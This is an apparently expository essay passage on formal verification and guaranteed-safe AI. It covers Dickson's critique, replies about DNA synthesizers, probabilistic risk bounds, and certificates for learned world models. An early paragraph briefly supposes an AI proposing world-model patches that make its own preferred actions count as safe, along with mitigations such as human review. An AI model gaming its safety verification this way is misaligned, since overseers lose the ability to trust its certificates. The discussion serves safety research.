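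### Data that the AI has influenced

A policy that avoids gusty wind produces no data about gusts. A general-purpose AI also changes how people behave. Suppose the hospital agent accepts price increases of up to 5 per cent without asking anyone. Suppliers who notice this will raise their prices by slightly less than 5 per cent each time. Old purchasing data do not show this behaviour, because it began in response to the agent. If the engineers revise the model and retrain the policy, the suppliers may adapt again, so deploying the new policy can make its certificate outdated.

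An AI that helps revise its own world model poses a further risk, because it could propose patches that make its preferred actions count as safe. Dalrymple's plan reduces this risk by giving the modelling work to separate AI models of roughly human-level ability and having people review the patches. Feng and colleagues' train filter takes a similar precaution on a small scale by hiding the measured values from the agent.

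### The case against proofs about the open world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no model of the physical world is accurate enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees about major AI threats. Its first example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the landing software was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

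Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

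Dickson also objects that, even if a proof is correct, users need to know that it describes the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Revisions make this worse because users need new evidence after every release. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions and suggests confidential computing and supply-chain security as starting points.

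Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but not to transform the modelling before superintelligence. Automated provers have since improved greatly, which fits the first prediction. There is less evidence about the second. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 professionals while building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, so modelling a single industry still took a lot of human knowledge.

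### How well the replies answer the critics

A reader replied to Dickson's essay that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a narrower claim about DNA. The paper's example is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this requires no simulation of a human body. The proof could cover every possible order, regardless of who or what sends it. The world model then doesn't need to describe the AI, so the AI's capabilities and its influence on the data don't matter. A newly discovered pathogen would add one entry to the list of prohibited pathogens and require a small recheck.

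This seems to be the most convincing reply, but it protects only against listed pathogens made on that machine. An AI that could act in many other ways would need a separate barrier for each. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety, and thinks it can't compete with generally capable AI.

Another reply is to make the uncertainty explicit. Dalrymple wants models that can contain both probabilities and ranges without probabilities, as the interval models for the drone do. This answers the objection that nobody knows the exact numbers, and wide ranges also reduce the number of rechecks. But wide ranges, like any wide family of models, lead to more cautious policies. If deliveries might take up to 60 days, the hospital needs 60 days of stock, and some medicines will expire on the shelf. If the ranges are so wide that no policy passes, the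 verifier keeps the system out of service, which is safe but useless. Ranges around the known quantities also don't cover something the model leaves out, such as a dye.

The comparison with cryptography and aircraft shows that a guarantee may need only part of the model to be right. The cart's proof needs only a lower limit on its braking rate, so it stays valid if the engineers are wrong about the colour of the wall or the exact strength of the brakes. One-sided limits like this survive many revisions. It is still unknown whether the safety of a general-purpose AI depends on a few such limits or on thousands. A few may be enough for the DNA machine, but nobody has yet proposed a convincing list for an agent that writes persuasive letters to strangers.

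### Proving a limit on the total risk

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider robots and vehicles whose surroundings are too complex for a proof that covers every case. They propose to prove a limit on the average risk instead. Let f(x) be 1 if a scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. The aim is to prove that

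E[f(x)] < θ,

where E is the average over the scenarios the system will meet and θ is an acceptable failure rate. Engineers then improve the system and prove a lower θ, and repeat this until the risk is low enough. The distribution of scenarios depends on both the system and its environment, so a change to either requires a recheck.

Such a recheck can require an enormous amount of data. He and colleagues cite thresholds of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below θ takes about 3/θ tests, provided every test succeeds. The robot would need to handle 30,000 items, which might be feasible after each major revision, but the aircraft would need 3 billion flight hours. Engineers would have to run most of the aircraft tests in a simulator, so the result would again depend on a world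 model.

Unlike a proof from a model, real-world tests can detect harms with unknown causes. If staff record allergic reactions as failures, a dye that causes them raises the measured risk even if nobody thought to include it in the model. But this works only for harms frequent enough to show up in the tests.

The proposal also deals with part of the feedback problem by separating variables that the system hardly affects, such as the weather, from those it affects strongly, such as the behaviour of people who interact with it. He and his colleagues use measured distributions for the first group and assume the worst case within legal and physical limits for the second. The hospital could assume, for example, that suppliers always raise prices as far as their contracts allow. Their article is a research roadmap, and they know of no autonomous vehicle proved free of crashes.

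### How far ahead a learned model is reliable

A learned world model can be accurate on average and still become useless after a few steps, because each prediction starts from the errors of the last. A method from 2026, the predictability certificate, calculates how many steps ahead the predictions remain within a given error. The answer depends on what the system does to small errors:

| Effect on existing errors | Time until an error of 0.01 reaches 1 | With a model ten times as accurate |
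|---|---|---|
| They double every day | 6.6 days | 10.0 days |
| They stay the same, and each day adds a new one of equal size | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| They halve every day, and each day adds a new one of equal size | Never (stays below 0.02) | Never (stays below 0.002) |

In the first row, the reliable period is ln(1/ε)/λ, where ε is the initial error and λ is its growth rate, here ln 2 per day. Better data therefore extend this period only slightly when errors grow exponentially. If errors in predicting the hospital's demand for a medicine grow this way during an epidemic, measuring more often helps more than refining the model.

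The method works best for models with built-in symmetry. If a warehouse has identical aisles, and both the real dynamics and the learned model are the same in each, an error bound for one aisle holds for the others, so engineers don't have to test every aisle. In an experiment with a learned model of 40 variables, a network with built-in symmetry recovered the growth rates of errors almost exactly, while ordinary networks failed. The calculated horizon also improved decisions about when to take new measurements when only a limited number were available.

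Without such symmetry, the method estimates the horizon from the growth rates in the learned model. Those rates may also be wrong, so the method checks the estimate against data the model has not seen, and shortens or withholds the horizon if they disagree. A horizon could help engineers decide how long an agent may rely on a prediction while a recheck runs. But it certifies only the prediction, so to learn whether an action is safe, engineers still have to compare the predicted error with the slack in a safety certificate, and nobody has written a certificate for the hospital agent.
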